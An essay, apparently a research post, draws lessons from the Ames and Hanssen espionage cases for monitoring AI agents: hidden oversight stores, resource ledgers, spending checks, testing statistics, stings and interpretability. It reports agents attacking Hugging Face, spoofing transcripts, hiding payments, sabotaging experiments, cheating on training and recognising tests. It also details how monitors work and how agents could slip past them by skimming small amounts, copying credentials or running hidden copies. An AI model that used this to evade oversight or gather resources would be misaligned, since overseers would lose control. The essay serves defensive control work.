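Monitoring rules, incident files, test plans and the reviewer's instructions belong in a separate system that working agents cannot reach with any account. A restricted folder in the shared system is weaker because it depends on every staff member setting the restriction correctly. The separate system needs its own search index, backups and access log. Without the log, it could end up as unsupervised as the private databases that some FBI units built.

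Some of the oversight team's documents will still end up on the agents' systems by mistake. The team can find them by regularly searching those systems for the names of open cases and tests. It should run the search from its own systems, where agents can't read the search terms and learn what to look for.

**Traces in ordinary records.** Hanssen searched administrative files for signs that his drop sites were under surveillance, and he judged the state of the molehunt partly from the absence of new documents. AI agents that handle budgets, calendars or computing schedules could find similar clues, such as a booking for a safety test or an invoice from an outside investigator. An owner can't hide all of these records, but neutral project names help, as does testing at irregular times, so that an agent can't infer anything from a week without tests.

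If an agent tries to reach the store, the system should answer as if nothing were there and silently alert a reviewer. With a human suspect, investigators might then wait and gather evidence, as the FBI did with Hanssen for about three months. Waiting is riskier with an agent that can copy thousands of files in the meantime. It is also less necessary, because the owner can pause that instance, preserve its working state and study it without giving it a chance to hide anything. But other instances that were working with it may notice its absence.

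The store also needs protection against changes, because hiding an investigation from agents achieves much less if they can alter the record of the incident. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary of the inquiry, reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

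### How suspicious is an agent that reads about its own tests?

An FBI employee rarely had a good reason to search the case files for their own name, but AI agents have many good reasons to read about how their work is checked. A programming agent asked to make software pass its tests has to read the tests. An agent whose request is refused may look up the rule so that it can follow it. An agent writing a paper on AI safety will read a lot about monitoring.

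So a search for oversight records may be weak evidence, and it is possible to work out how weak. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a session is harmful after an alert are

odds before × (share of harmful sessions that search ÷ share of harmless sessions that search).

In the earlier example, ten of a million sessions a day are harmful. If half of those ten look for oversight records, and 0.5% of harmless sessions do too, reviewers get 5 real alerts and about 5,000 false ones a day. A session that looks for these records is about 100 times more likely to be harmful than the average session, but about 99.9% of the alerts are still false.

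Now suppose the owner openly gives agents whatever an honest one would need, such as the rules, the reason for each refusal and the tests that belong to the task. Far fewer harmless sessions would then have a reason to try the separate store. If only 1 in 100,000 did, there would be about 10 harmless alerts a day alongside the 5 real ones, so a third of all alerts would be real. These figures are invented, but an alert should be stronger evidence of a real threat when honest agents can learn more by permitted means.

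An owner can measure this too, by running agents on tasks known to be harmless and counting how often they set off the alert. The result will depend on the tasks, since an agent that repairs monitoring software would set off the alert constantly. That is another reason to give such repairs to people or to a model the software does not monitor.

In the July 2026 incident, AI agents attacked another company. According to noze, the motive that METR's investigators reconstructed was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which sounds harmless. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board took part in the attack, and the other 500 or so did not. Curiosity about scoring is therefore a poor guide to what any one agent will do next. The alert should depend on what the agent tried to reach, and the reviewer can consider its reasons afterwards.

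### What to publish when models read everything

A model can learn about its oversight without opening a protected file, because developers train models on public text. If someone posts a test plan online this year, next year's models may learn it in training. That would not trigger a silent alert, because the agent would have nothing to look up. A misplaced FBI paper gave Hanssen an advantage over one investigation, whereas a published test plan could reach every instance of many models. Developers can try to filter the plan out of the training data, but they may miss text elsewhere that quotes or discusses it.

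A sensible test is whether a control would still work if the agent knew about it. Cryptographers have long followed a similar rule. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Access limits pass this test, and so do random checks if nobody can predict which sessions reviewers will pick. A planted test case fails because it works only if the agent does not recognise it.

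| Material | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Rules for agents, and how they can report a problem | Everything |
| Detection and false-alarm rates | Overall figures; a breakdown by type of misconduct would show which types usually go unnoticed |
| Alert settings and the reviewer's instructions | A general description |
| Test scenarios | Nothing while they are in use; later release still shows models what tests look like |
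| Open investigations | Nothing that could identify the suspect model or the evidence |
| Closed incidents | Causes, damage and repairs, without instructions for repeating them |

Too much secrecy also does harm. The commission complained that American agencies did not learn from one another's security failures. In 1994 the CIA's inspector general described the danger of Ames's computer access, but the following year the FBI introduced ACS with the weaknesses that Hanssen went on to exploit. Companies that hide their incidents from one another will probably also repeat them.

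Secrecy can also protect the people in charge from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell when it does. The Hanssen inquiries dealt with this by having independent investigators examine the secrets and publish their conclusions. The inspector general gave the FBI all three versions of the 2003 report to check for errors and classified material, and made the changes it considered appropriate. The public still has to take some conclusions on trust, such as the 2007 finding that ACS had become considerably safer, but they come from an office that had just criticised the FBI at length.

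Outside scrutiny of AI companies has a weaker basis. The three investigators of the July incident worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, unpaid. Wijk and colleagues stated at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Other investigators should do the same, because it lets readers judge whether the gaps matter. One reader still objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for access and then taken credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash, and wanted the law to require this if companies would not grant it. Such investigators could examine the test plans and alert settings in private, where no model would learn from them, and the company could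 not choose which of its failures they reported.

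## Monitoring money, and what an agent might acquire instead

Someone who sells secrets has to put the money somewhere, and Ames and Hanssen both put large amounts into bank accounts in their own names. An employer with the right to see those accounts could have compared the deposits with their salaries. The CIA made that comparison seven years late, and the FBI had no programme for making it while Hanssen was spying.

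### What Ames earned and what he spent

Ames's debts in early 1985 were not enormous. His divorce agreement required him to pay his first wife $12,600 in instalments and to pay off $33,350 in credit cards and other bills, a total of $45,950. He asked the KGB for close to that amount, $50,000. After that first payment, the KGB gave him between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash at a time, and by May 1989 it had paid him more than $1.8 million. His CIA salary was less than $70,000 a year.

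According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, Ames took home $336,164 in pay between April 1985 and November 1993 and spent at least $1,397,300. He paid $540,000 in cash for a house in Arlington, Virginia, in August 1989, and his credit card payments came to $455,000. Each of these amounts was more than his take-home pay for the whole period.

Tax investigators have a standard way to estimate hidden income from figures like these:

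unexplained income = spending + growth in savings − known income.

Ames spent $1,061,136 more than he was paid, not counting anything he saved. By mid-1993 investigators had completed a fuller analysis and put his unexplained income at $1,326,310.

Ames made some effort to hide the money. American banks had to report cash deposits above $10,000, so he usually deposited less than that. After meeting his KGB handler in Caracas in October 1992, he made twelve such deposits, totaling $86,700. While posted to Rome, he carried cash to Zurich and put at least $950,000 into two Swiss accounts, one of them in his mother-in-law's name.

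His explanations were less careful. He told a friend that his wife's uncle had bought the house to celebrate the birth of the couple's son. He and his wife told their title insurance agent that they had used an inheritance, and he had a notarised letter prepared that made the house look like a gift from his mother-in-law. Anyone who had collected all three stories would have seen that they did not match.

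### Seven years to compare two lists

The investigation finally turned towards Ames when investigators compared the dates of his bank deposits with those of his approved meetings with Chuvakhin, the Soviet diplomat, and found that many matched. The table shows earlier points at which a check could have exposed him.

| When | What someone could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | Whether his cash deposits followed his meetings with Chuvakhin | Nobody asked for his bank records |
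| 1986–89, in Rome | How he paid for frequent travel and phone bills of $5,000 a month | The security officer raised his spending, but colleagues believed his wife was rich |
| Late 1989 | How he had bought a house with no mortgage on record | The only investigator left for a two-month course and nobody replaced him |
| December 1990 | Records from all his banks | Security staff checked only his credit union |
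| July 1991 | Whether his wife's family was rich | An officer in Bogotá, with very limited information, reported that it was well off |

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the CIA could have used existing law to get Ames's bank records in 1989, three years before it did, and that investigators could have obtained the crucial deposit records from 1986. Security officials later said they had not known they could ask other banks. Ames reached the top of a list of 29 priority suspects in August 1991, but the first letters to banks did not go out until ten months later.

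Some of the checks the CIA ran were poorly suited to finding a rich spy. A routine credit check in September 1990 showed nothing unusual, because credit reports mainly list what people owe and Ames had bought his house without borrowing. He had borrowed $25,000 towards a Jaguar worth about $49,000, which made the car look less suspicious. The CIA Inspector General found that the agency did not consider the first results of the financial inquiry particularly significant, although they included several large cash transactions.

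The investigator had some reason for caution. In 1988 he had looked into another officer in the Soviet division who was spending far more than a CIA salary. The inquiry took a year, and the officer then showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. Ames gave a similar explanation for his money, and the earlier case may have made it easier to believe. The CIA lacked independent evidence. Ames told the inspector general's team that he had expected someone to ask about the house and had his gift letter ready, so a polite interview might only have let him present it.

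Even a prompt financial check might have come too late for Ames's first victims. The KGB paid him on 17 May 1985, and he gave away more than ten sources on 13 June. A monthly review of his accounts might just have caught the payment in time. An annual review would have been too late for those sources, but it could still have prevented years of later losses.

### Hanssen's gym bag and savings account

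Hanssen's colleagues saw nothing ostentatious about the way he lived. He hid KGB cash, sometimes up to $100,000, in a gym bag in a closet at home. He also deposited large sums in a savings account under his own name at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General could not account for much of the money, but Hanssen clearly spent some of it on cars, an extension to his house and his children's private schools. He also bought a Mercedes and jewels for a stripper he had a relationship with for a year, and paid for her to join him on an official trip to Hong Kong.

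By the late 1990s Hanssen was near the top of the FBI pay scale but in debt. He owed money on credit cards, cars and bank loans, and still had school fees to pay. His mother had given him more than $94,000 in the mid-1990s, then told him in 1997 that she was running out of money. He said that when he went back to the KGB in 1999, he wanted about $100,000 to stabilise his finances until he could retire and find a private-sector job.

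A check in the late 1980s would have had to look for unexplained wealth, and a check in 1998 for signs of financial trouble. The inspectors recommended looking for both through an annual, computer-based disclosure programme. Employees with access to sensitive information would disclose every account they or their immediate family held, and someone would analyse the forms for unusual movements of money and extreme debt.

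Hanssen told the inspectors that meaningful financial disclosure would have deterred him more than any other security measure. His behaviour gives this some support, since he probably would not have used a bank so close to the office if he had expected anyone to look. But he might have left more money in the gym bag instead. A disclosure form would then have changed how he hid his income without stopping him from spying, though it would also have made the money less useful to him, because it is hard to pay school fees in cash for years without anyone noticing.

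### The new rules and how the FBI used them

Within months of Ames's arrest, Congress passed the Counterintelligence and Security Enhancements Act as part of the October 1994 intelligence bill. The act required the president to set common rules for access to classified information. Employees who wanted access would have to consent in writing to let investigators obtain their financial records, credit reports and records of foreign travel. The consent would last for as long as they had access and for three years afterwards. The grounds for using it included debts or wealth that the agency could not explain.

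President Bill Clinton put these rules into effect in August 1995 with Executive Order 12968, which required agencies to identify employees who regularly handled the most sensitive material, such as the identities of covert agents. Those employees had to file financial reports that also covered their spouses and dependent children, and agency heads could require some of them to file every year. In remarks printed with the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence report, Senator Howard Metzenbaum credited intelligence staff with calmly accepting these intrusions on their privacy, although very few of them would ever betray secrets.

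When Hanssen resumed spying, four years after the order, the FBI still had not asked him for a detailed financial form. Its disclosure programme began only in August 2003. It covers employees and contractors with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), intelligence that requires special handling on top of an ordinary clearance. Software collects the forms and does a first analysis. Senior executives filed first, in an October 2003 pilot. In its 2007 follow-up, DOJ OIG reported that about 10,000 people had to file in 2006, and that the FBI hoped to include all 19,000 with SCI access by 2008. DOJ OIG called this considerable progress and thought the FBI would probably meet its goal.

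These figures measure how many people filled in a form. The public version of the review does not give how many filings were suspicious, how many the FBI investigated, or how often an investigation found anything. It is therefore good evidence that the FBI had built the programme, but it does little to show that the programme could catch a spy.

The case of Leandro Aragoncillo, the analyst who passed documents to Philippine officials, shows how a financial check can fall short. He applied to the FBI in April 2003. The credit report the FBI obtained in March 2004, during his background investigation, showed heavy debts and a substantial payment to a creditor the month before. The money for that payment may have had an innocent source, but according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI looked no further into his finances, and his security file recorded that the credit report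 "disclosed no pertinent information".

The disclosure programme would apparently not have covered him either. Only people with SCI access had to file, and the FBI had refused him that access because two of his siblings were not American citizens. Because of this concern about foreign ties, he was in the group whose finances the FBI examined less closely, yet he could still search thousands of classified files in ACS.

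### Spies whom a bank statement would not reveal

Some spies take hardly any money. Ana Montes, an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba because she opposed American policy in Latin America, and did so for about sixteen years until her arrest in 2001. She accepted little beyond her expenses, so comparing her salary with her spending would have shown almost nothing.

Small payments are also easy to miss. In his first period of spying, Hanssen received at least $21,000 over about a year and a half, or roughly $1,200 a month. A second job or help from a parent could explain that much, and his mother did later give him money. A spy who uses the first payments to clear debts may even look more reliable on a credit report.

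Ordinary debt causes the opposite problem because it is so common. Suppose 3% of the FBI's 19,000 filers, or 570 people, have finances odd enough to justify an inquiry. If two of them are spies, investigators have to clear 568 innocent people, and the CIA's inquiry into the officer with the inheritance took a year. An agency can shorten the list by looking first at people who had access to something that has leaked. The joint CIA and FBI team eventually did this with Ames, but he was the only one of its 29 priority suspects whose finances it examined, because only he was known to have unexplained wealth.

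### A ledger instead of a bank statement

Most AI agents have no salary, bank account or family, so financial disclosure does not work if an owner applies it to them unchanged. Paying a model would not fix this, because there would still be no reason to expect a disloyal model to want more money for its own sake.

Investigators asked whether Ames had more than he could have come by honestly, and the same comparison may still be useful for AI agents. An owner can make it using a ledger of what an agent could gather and use: computing time, passwords and access keys, accounts with outside services, money, and running copies of itself. Only trials could show how well this proposal works.

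For each resource, the calculation is

unexplained amount = amount held or used − amount that someone authorised.

The amount an agent is authorised to have and the amount it holds or uses must come from different sources. The authorised amount comes from the people or systems that approve requests. The amount held or used comes from whoever supplies the resource, such as the computing provider's bill or the system that issues keys. The agent's own account of its use should not count towards either figure. The CIA made that mistake with Ames when it accepted his story that his money came from his wife's family.

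Suppose an owner approves 20 copies of a model for a week's programming work. At the end of the week, an independent count gives these results.

| Resource | Authorised or explained | Independent count | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| Processor-hours | 1,940 in task records | 2,260 on the provider's bill | 320 |
| Working access keys | 24 | 27 | 3 |
| Accounts with outside services | 5 | 6 | 1 |
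| Purchases | $4,150 in receipts | $4,150 in charges | $0 |

A check of purchases alone would find nothing wrong, but the other rows suggest what happened. Two extra copies running for 160 hours each would use exactly 320 processor-hours, and the three extra keys could belong to the two copies and the outside account. If the owner had only checked usage against a budget of 2,000 processor-hours, it would have been 260 hours over, which the owner might have attributed to a task that ran long.

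None of this proves bad intent. An engineer may have started the two copies for a test and forgotten to record them. The CIA officer in 1988 also had an innocent explanation, having really married into money. But the owner now knows what to ask and whom to ask, and can pause the two copies until someone answers.

An agent might also take amounts too small to notice, as Ames did with his deposits. Suppose the count of processor-hours is typically wrong by about 10 hours a week, as often too high as too low. An agent that takes 10 extra hours a week can't be detected in any single week. Over *n* weeks it takes 10*n* hours, while the random errors partly cancel and add up to only about 10√*n*. After nine weeks the agent has taken 90 hours against a typical error of 30, and after a year 520 against about 72. The owner should therefore keep a running total for each model as well as each copy,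 since 200 copies could each take very little. The method fails if the meter always errs in the same direction, because that error would look like theft.

Credentials are harder to track than Ames's money because an agent can copy a colleague's password and leave the original in place, so counting passwords won't reveal the copy. The ledger therefore has to record where each credential is used and by which agent. Credentials that expire after an hour limit the damage from any copy the owner doesn't notice.

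The ledger also covers only what the owner can see. Ames owned two apartments and a farm in Colombia, and a check of Virginia banks would not have found them. If an agent started a copy of itself on a stranger's computer, the copy would not appear on the owner's computing bill. The owner would have to stop the copy from leaving by controlling what the agent can send.

### Agents with a credit card

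Some agents can now buy things through their users' accounts. Financial monitoring needs much less adaptation for these agents because they spend real money, and a bank or card company usually keeps its own record of it.

A spending cap alone won't catch unrequested purchases that keep the total under the limit. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight and one night in a hotel for no more than $600. The agent spends $412 on the flight, $138 on the hotel and $45 on computing credit. The total is $595, which is within the cap, but someone who matched each charge to the request would see that the user never asked for computing credit. Refunds should be checked against the request too, because an agent could cancel the hotel and take the refund as store credit, which wouldn't appear on the card statement. The simplest rule is that refunds must go back to the card used for the purchase.

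An agent's wrongdoing will not always be at its user's expense. When GPT-5.5 hid the $35,000 payment to a company founder in the simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the model gained nothing, so a list of its own holdings would have shown nothing wrong. For agents that handle an organisation's money, the ledger should also show who receives each payment and who requested it, and someone other than the requester should check the entry.

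Such records reveal a lot about the people an agent serves, since a list of its purchases for someone may include medicines, gifts and travel plans. Employees agreed to intrusive financial disclosure in exchange for a clearance, but ordinary users have made no such agreement. The company running the agent should therefore be able to match charges to requests without letting its staff browse users' purchase histories.

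### Harm that requires no new resources

Tracking an agent's money and other resources would miss much of the harm it could do. An agent can delete a database, leak a file or spoil an experiment with the access it already has. The Gemini 3.1 Pro agents that secretly interfered with a simulated experiment did not need money or extra copies of themselves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently trying to find out how their evaluation worked, and that kind of knowledge is very hard to quantify.

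The KGB's money helped investigators because the payments left a trail, though Ames and Hanssen did not need the money to copy documents. An agent that sabotages its owner's work for its own reasons, or that misunderstands its instructions, has no buyer, so there are no payments to trace.

A ledger works better against slower plans. AI theorists have long argued that an agent with almost any ambitious long-term goal would have reason to gather computing power, money and access first, since these are useful for so many things. For example, an agent that wanted to keep running after its owner tried to shut it down would need somewhere to run and a way to pay for it. Here the timing would favour the owner more than it favoured the CIA, because Ames received most of his money as a reward after he had betrayed his sources, while an agent would need its extra copies and keys before it could carry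 out its plan. A daily count might find them while there was still time to take them away.

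## Vetting, polygraphs and undercover tests

Vetting is meant to determine whether an insider should have access, while access limits, audit logs and ledgers deal with what the insider does. It includes background checks, interviews and, in some agencies, polygraph tests. The CIA polygraphed Ames twice while he was spying and passed him both times. The FBI vetted Hanssen only once more in the 25 years after it hired him.

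### How Ames passed

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while someone answers questions, and an examiner judges from the charts whether the answers are honest. Ames took one on 2 May 1986, a year after he began spying. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, he reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had "pitched" him, meaning tried to recruit him. Ames said that his work involved pitching Soviets and he worried about being pitched himself in Rome. The examiner ran the questions again and passed him.

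The FBI looked at the same charts in June 1993 and concluded that the CIA had never resolved this reaction. The FBI also saw signs of deception in Ames's answers about disclosing classified material. But it was already investigating him by then, which may have influenced its reading.

By late 1990 the CIA's investigators wanted to polygraph Ames because of his unexplained money. They were afraid of alerting him, so they waited for his next routine polygraph, due in 1991. The background check that went with it was thorough. One colleague understood that he had paid cash for his house, and another pointed out that his salary did not explain his spending. A third did not think he was a spy but would not have been surprised to learn that he was. The security officer who assessed these interviews saw no counterintelligence implications. The polygraph examiner never saw the interviews, because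 the background check was finished on 12 April, the day of the test.

The examiner asked Ames whether he was concealing any financial difficulties. He answered no and showed no reaction. His answer was close to the truth, because the KGB had paid him more than $1.8 million.

During the polygraph, Ames reacted when asked about hiding contacts with foreigners. The examiner stopped after several hours and called the test incomplete. Four days later a different examiner repeated the test, and Ames passed. The first examiner wrote in the file that he did not think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation". The investigators still became less suspicious, and the result helped persuade them to pause the inquiry that autumn.

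Several polygraph examiners later told the CIA's inspector general that their colleagues had been too friendly. They argued that someone who does not fear detection may not show the physical signs the test relies on. Ames's account only partly fits this explanation, because he remembered being "tremendously worried" before the 1986 test. He said the KGB never trained him to beat the polygraph and just told him to relax.

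The CIA dismissed Edward Lee Howard in 1983 because of damaging admissions he made during a polygraph test. But by then he already knew about the Moscow operations that he later betrayed.

### Hanssen's only reinvestigation

The FBI first reinvestigated Hanssen in 1996, twenty years after hiring him. The check raised questions about his finances and his contacts with a Russian defector, but nobody pursued them. He was not in touch with the Russians that year, but a serious look at his finances might still have revealed the KGB cash he had deposited in the late 1980s.

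The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that this was typical. The FBI's investigators could not see an employee's personnel file, security file or credit reports. They mostly interviewed references the employee had supplied, never interviewed the employee, and did not have to analyse what they collected.

After Ames's arrest, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraph tests. The FBI's most senior leaders refused, largely because they worried that honest employees would fail. They changed course only after Hanssen's arrest. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the number of people subject to periodic or random tests rose from 550 to 18,384 between 2001 and 2005. The count included contractors and other outsiders as well as FBI staff.

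Far fewer people took a test. The FBI gave 4,721 tests in fiscal years 2002 to 2005, about 1,180 a year. Testing 18,384 people once every five years would take about 3,700 tests a year. The programme was still growing, and the FBI later told the inspectors that it had increased the number of random tests.

Leandro Aragoncillo took his polygraph in April 2004, before he joined the FBI as an analyst. The examiner asked whether he had ever disclosed classified information to an unauthorised person. He said no, although he had been doing so from the White House, and the examiner found no sign of deception.

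The FBI also failed to keep to the one restriction that his vetting produced. It had ruled him ineligible for Sensitive Compartmented Information, but a specialist later gave him access, apparently without checking his answers on a questionnaire. This access also nominally brought him within the financial disclosure programme.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The FBI leaders who worried about false positives had good reason to. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the scientific evidence, describes a hypothetical agency that tests 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The test has an assumed accuracy index of 0.90, which means roughly that a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The agency still has to decide how deceptive a chart must look for an employee to fail.

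| Result | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies among those who pass | 1 in 4,197 | about 1 in 1,245 |

At the first threshold, the agency catches eight of the ten spies but has to investigate 1,606 people to find them. If the FBI had tested all 18,384 people in its programme at that threshold, about 2,900 honest ones would have failed. At the second threshold, the agency falsely accuses only 39 people but misses eight of the ten spies. The second threshold classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone would classify 99.9% correctly.

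The last row matters most for the Ames case. Before any test, each employee has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy. Passing at the second threshold lowers that only to about 1 in 1,245, too small a change to justify dropping an inquiry.

A polygraph is more useful once investigators have a short list of suspects. If exactly one of the 29 priority suspects in the Ames case was the spy, each had a 3.4% chance of being guilty before the test. Failing at the second threshold would raise that to about 65%, but passing would lower it only to 2.8%.

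Real tests probably do worse than this. The council found 57 studies good enough to use, all of them about specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Employee screening is harder because it asks vaguer questions, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information?", which leave an honest person wondering what counts. The council also worried that a spy with enough motivation and help could learn to pass. Doctors can follow an unreliable screening test with a better one, but the polygraph has no such follow-up. The council therefore advised that, if agencies used polygraph screening at all, a failed test should only trigger an investigation and never decide someone's career.

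The usual reply is that a test can deter people even if it detects few of them. The council accepted this, and thought that polygraph programmes probably discourage some violations, put off some bad applicants and lead some people to confess. The Justice Department's inspectors likewise called random testing "a critical tool" for deterring espionage. Ames also said that expecting a test might have stopped him in 1985.

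The polygraph's deterrent effect depends on what employees believe about the test, but the council warned that overconfidence in it could lead officials to relax other precautions. Passing can also encourage a spy to continue. Ames said that passing in 1986 had given him confidence, though the prospect of a test might have deterred him before he began spying.

An AI agent has no pulse for a polygraph to measure, and the deterrence argument is weak for an insider that may not fear any consequence. But the arithmetic in the table applies to any test for identifying a few untrustworthy insiders.

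### From five-year checks to continuous vetting

Checking employees every five years gives a spy a lot of time between checks. The American government has been replacing these periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting, in which computers keep checking official records and alert someone when an employee's record changes. The reform covers the armed forces, civilian staff and contractors. *Trusted Workforce 2.0*, the government's page on the reform, describes the old methods as decades old and no longer adequate.

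GAO reported in 2025 that, according to the council in charge of the reform, every employee in a national security post was already enrolled. Employees in "public trust" posts, which carry responsibility but no access to secrets, were due to follow by October 2025, though GAO noted delays. In February 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs a large vetting service, announced that it was extending Rap Back, through which the FBI reports new arrests, to more contractors' employees (DCSA 2026).

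The agency stopped requesting periodic reinvestigations that June, according to *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026). About 948,000 contractor employees were enrolled, roughly a quarter of the total. The Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in a single quarter and took an average of 13 days to review them. It rated 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or about 10,000 alerts, as high. Contractors complained that unresolved alerts kept some employees from moving to new posts.

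These figures measure workload. They don't include how many alerts uncovered a real threat, so they can't show whether continuous vetting catches more spies than the old system.

Automated record checks would probably have had mixed results with Ames and Hanssen. Hanssen's growing debts in the late 1990s might have triggered an alert. Ames's credit record looked normal, so an alert would have required a check on large cash deposits. The most revealing facts in his 1991 reinvestigation came from interviews with colleagues, and no database of arrests and debts would have contained them. An agency that relies on records should still talk to the people who work with an employee.

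### Testing a model before it gets access

Before giving an AI agent real access, its owner can test the model in a copy of the workplace, with invented files and accounts, on tasks that give it a chance to misbehave. This is the nearest equivalent to a background check on a job applicant, and it provides more direct evidence than a polygraph, which only suggests what someone may have done. If the model deletes a record in a test, the owner can see that it did so, study the circumstances and run them again.

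A clean result is harder to interpret. A model that misbehaved in 0.3% of sessions would still have about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 tests in a row. So after 1,000 clean tests, the owner can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. If an organisation's agents run a million sessions a day, almost 3,000 of those could still be harmful. To lower the limit to one a day, the owner would need about three million clean tests.

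Even that calculation assumes that the tests resemble the work. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over. The tests also have to cover the right behaviour. A model that never leaks a file when asked to in a chat may still leak one when it has an email account. The question about financial difficulties missed Ames's wealth in a similar way.

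The owner should count every test, including the ones that went badly. When Ames's first polygraph session in 1991 went wrong, the CIA brought him back and relied on the second. Suppose a test catches an untrustworthy model 80% of the time, and the owner allows one retake. If the results are independent, the model fails both tests only 64% of the time, so the retake raises its chance of getting through from 20% to 36%.

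The developer will do much of this testing. An owner can use the developer's results to choose a model, but the developer doesn't know which files, tools and instructions the agent will have, so the owner should run at least some tests with the permissions the agent will have.

### Retesting after a change

Graves argues that intelligence agencies should recheck AI models as they recheck cleared officers, instead of approving a model once when they buy it. An officer can fall into debt or grow bitter without telling anyone, so it makes sense to recheck officers periodically. But a model's weights stay the same until someone changes them, so its owner should retest it mainly when something has changed.

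| What changed | What to test again |
|---|---|
| The developer supplied a new version, even under the same name | Everything, because the old results describe a different model |
| The owner rewrote the agent's instructions | The tasks they affect, especially where two instructions conflict |
| The agent received a new tool or permission | What it does with the new access, alone and combined with the old |
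| The agent moved to a different kind of work | Realistic examples of that work |
| Researchers found a new kind of fault | Whether this model has it, even though the model itself is unchanged |

The FBI moved Hanssen from one sensitive post to another for years without reinvestigating him. The inspectors recommended that the FBI consider closer scrutiny of employees with unusually broad access. Owners of AI agents can apply the same principle by devoting most of their testing to the agents that could do the most damage.

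Retesting can show whether a change made a model worse, which is easier to establish than whether the model is safe. The owner runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and compares the results. Small differences take many runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that misconduct has risen from 1% of sessions to 2%, an owner needs about 2,300 runs of each version. An employer couldn't repeat the same test on an employee that many times, but a model may complete the runs overnight.

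Scheduled retesting still has some use for an agent that keeps notes between tasks, because its behavior can change gradually without anyone altering its weights or instructions. The owner can test a copy without notes alongside the one with months of notes, and clear the notes if the two behave differently.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers it computes internally. Some tools translate part of this activity into ordinary language. Graves calls this a second channel of evidence, because an examiner can compare it with the model's written answer. When the two disagree, as they did for the Claude model that cheated on a training task, the owner has a reason to investigate that they might have missed by reviewing only the answer.

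Graves cautions that the translation is only partial, and that it neither reads a model's mind nor fully explains how the model works. Such tools are therefore a poor choice as a primary defence.

An owner should treat these translations much as the National Research Council wanted agencies to treat the polygraph. The owner should investigate any worrying result, but should not end an inquiry because of a reassuring one. The CIA's investigators made the mistake of accepting a reassuring polygraph result from Ames in 1991. A translation can also be fluent but wrong, and a reader may trust a clear English sentence more than a polygraph chart.

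These tools have two advantages over the polygraph. First, an owner can follow up a worrying result with a better test by copying the agent as it was at that moment, changing one detail of the task and running it many times. Second, researchers can measure how well the tools work by training a model to have a particular hidden fault and seeing whether examiners who don't know about the fault can find it. Polygraph researchers rarely knew for certain who was lying, except in mock crimes. But a tool that finds planted faults may miss ones that arose by themselves.

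Inspection also requires access to the model's weights, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have. They have to rely on the developer to inspect the model, and should ask how often the inspection tools miss known faults.

### Stings on employees and on models

In an undercover test, investigators give an insider a chance to misbehave and watch what happens. In the conversation *Control & Computer Security*, the former FBI agent Steve Kelly said agencies rarely try this on staff because posing convincingly as a foreign spy takes skill and a great deal of time. It also risks entrapment, which he described as inducing people to do something they were not otherwise predisposed to do. Investigators therefore need grounds for suspicion first. Kelly thought it would be highly unusual to pick an employee at random and see whether they would sell secrets.

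Organisations do run cheaper tests on everybody. Many send their staff fake phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Kelly admitted falling for one and had never heard of anyone losing a job over it. The US Transportation Security Administration sends weapons through its airport checkpoints to see whether screeners find them. These tests measure carelessness or the quality of a procedure, which is much easier than measuring loyalty.

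A person who suspects a sting will also behave well. When Hanssen approached the Russian officer in the garage in 1993, the Russians apparently took it for an official American provocation. If it had been a loyalty test, the officer would have passed by refusing the package, but his examiners would have learned little about how he would respond to an offer he thought was real.

A model has no constitutional rights, as Kelly pointed out, so its owner can test it at random without grounds for suspicion. The effort is also easier to justify. Shlegeris, who was interviewing Kelly, compared a model to an employee who lives for a million years, on whom an employer could reasonably spend 1,000 person-years of undercover work, or 0.1% of the employee's working life. Kelly agreed and added that an owner could run many copies of the test if it could pay for the computing.

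If a realistic undercover test costs $50,000 to design and run, giving one to each of the 18,384 people in the FBI's polygraph programme would cost about $919 million. For a model whose copies run a million sessions a day for 90 days, one test at that price would cost less than a tenth of a cent per session, and 100 different tests would cost about six cents per session.

A test result for one copy of an AI agent applies to other copies with the same weights, instructions and tools, but it is less certain to apply to a copy that has a different job or months of its own notes. The owner should therefore repeat some of the tests in each important role, and mix them into ordinary work instead of running them all before deployment. The fake task must not cause real harm, so any payment, message or deletion has to happen in a dummy system.

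Entrapment weakens the evidence from a test even where it poses no legal problem. If a test leaves a model no acceptable way to finish its task, as Anthropic's agentic misalignment study did, a failure reveals little about how the model would behave in ordinary work. A fairer test includes an honest option, such as asking a person for help. The owner can then vary the pressure on the model and record when it stops choosing that option.

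## Collecting warnings and acting on suspicion

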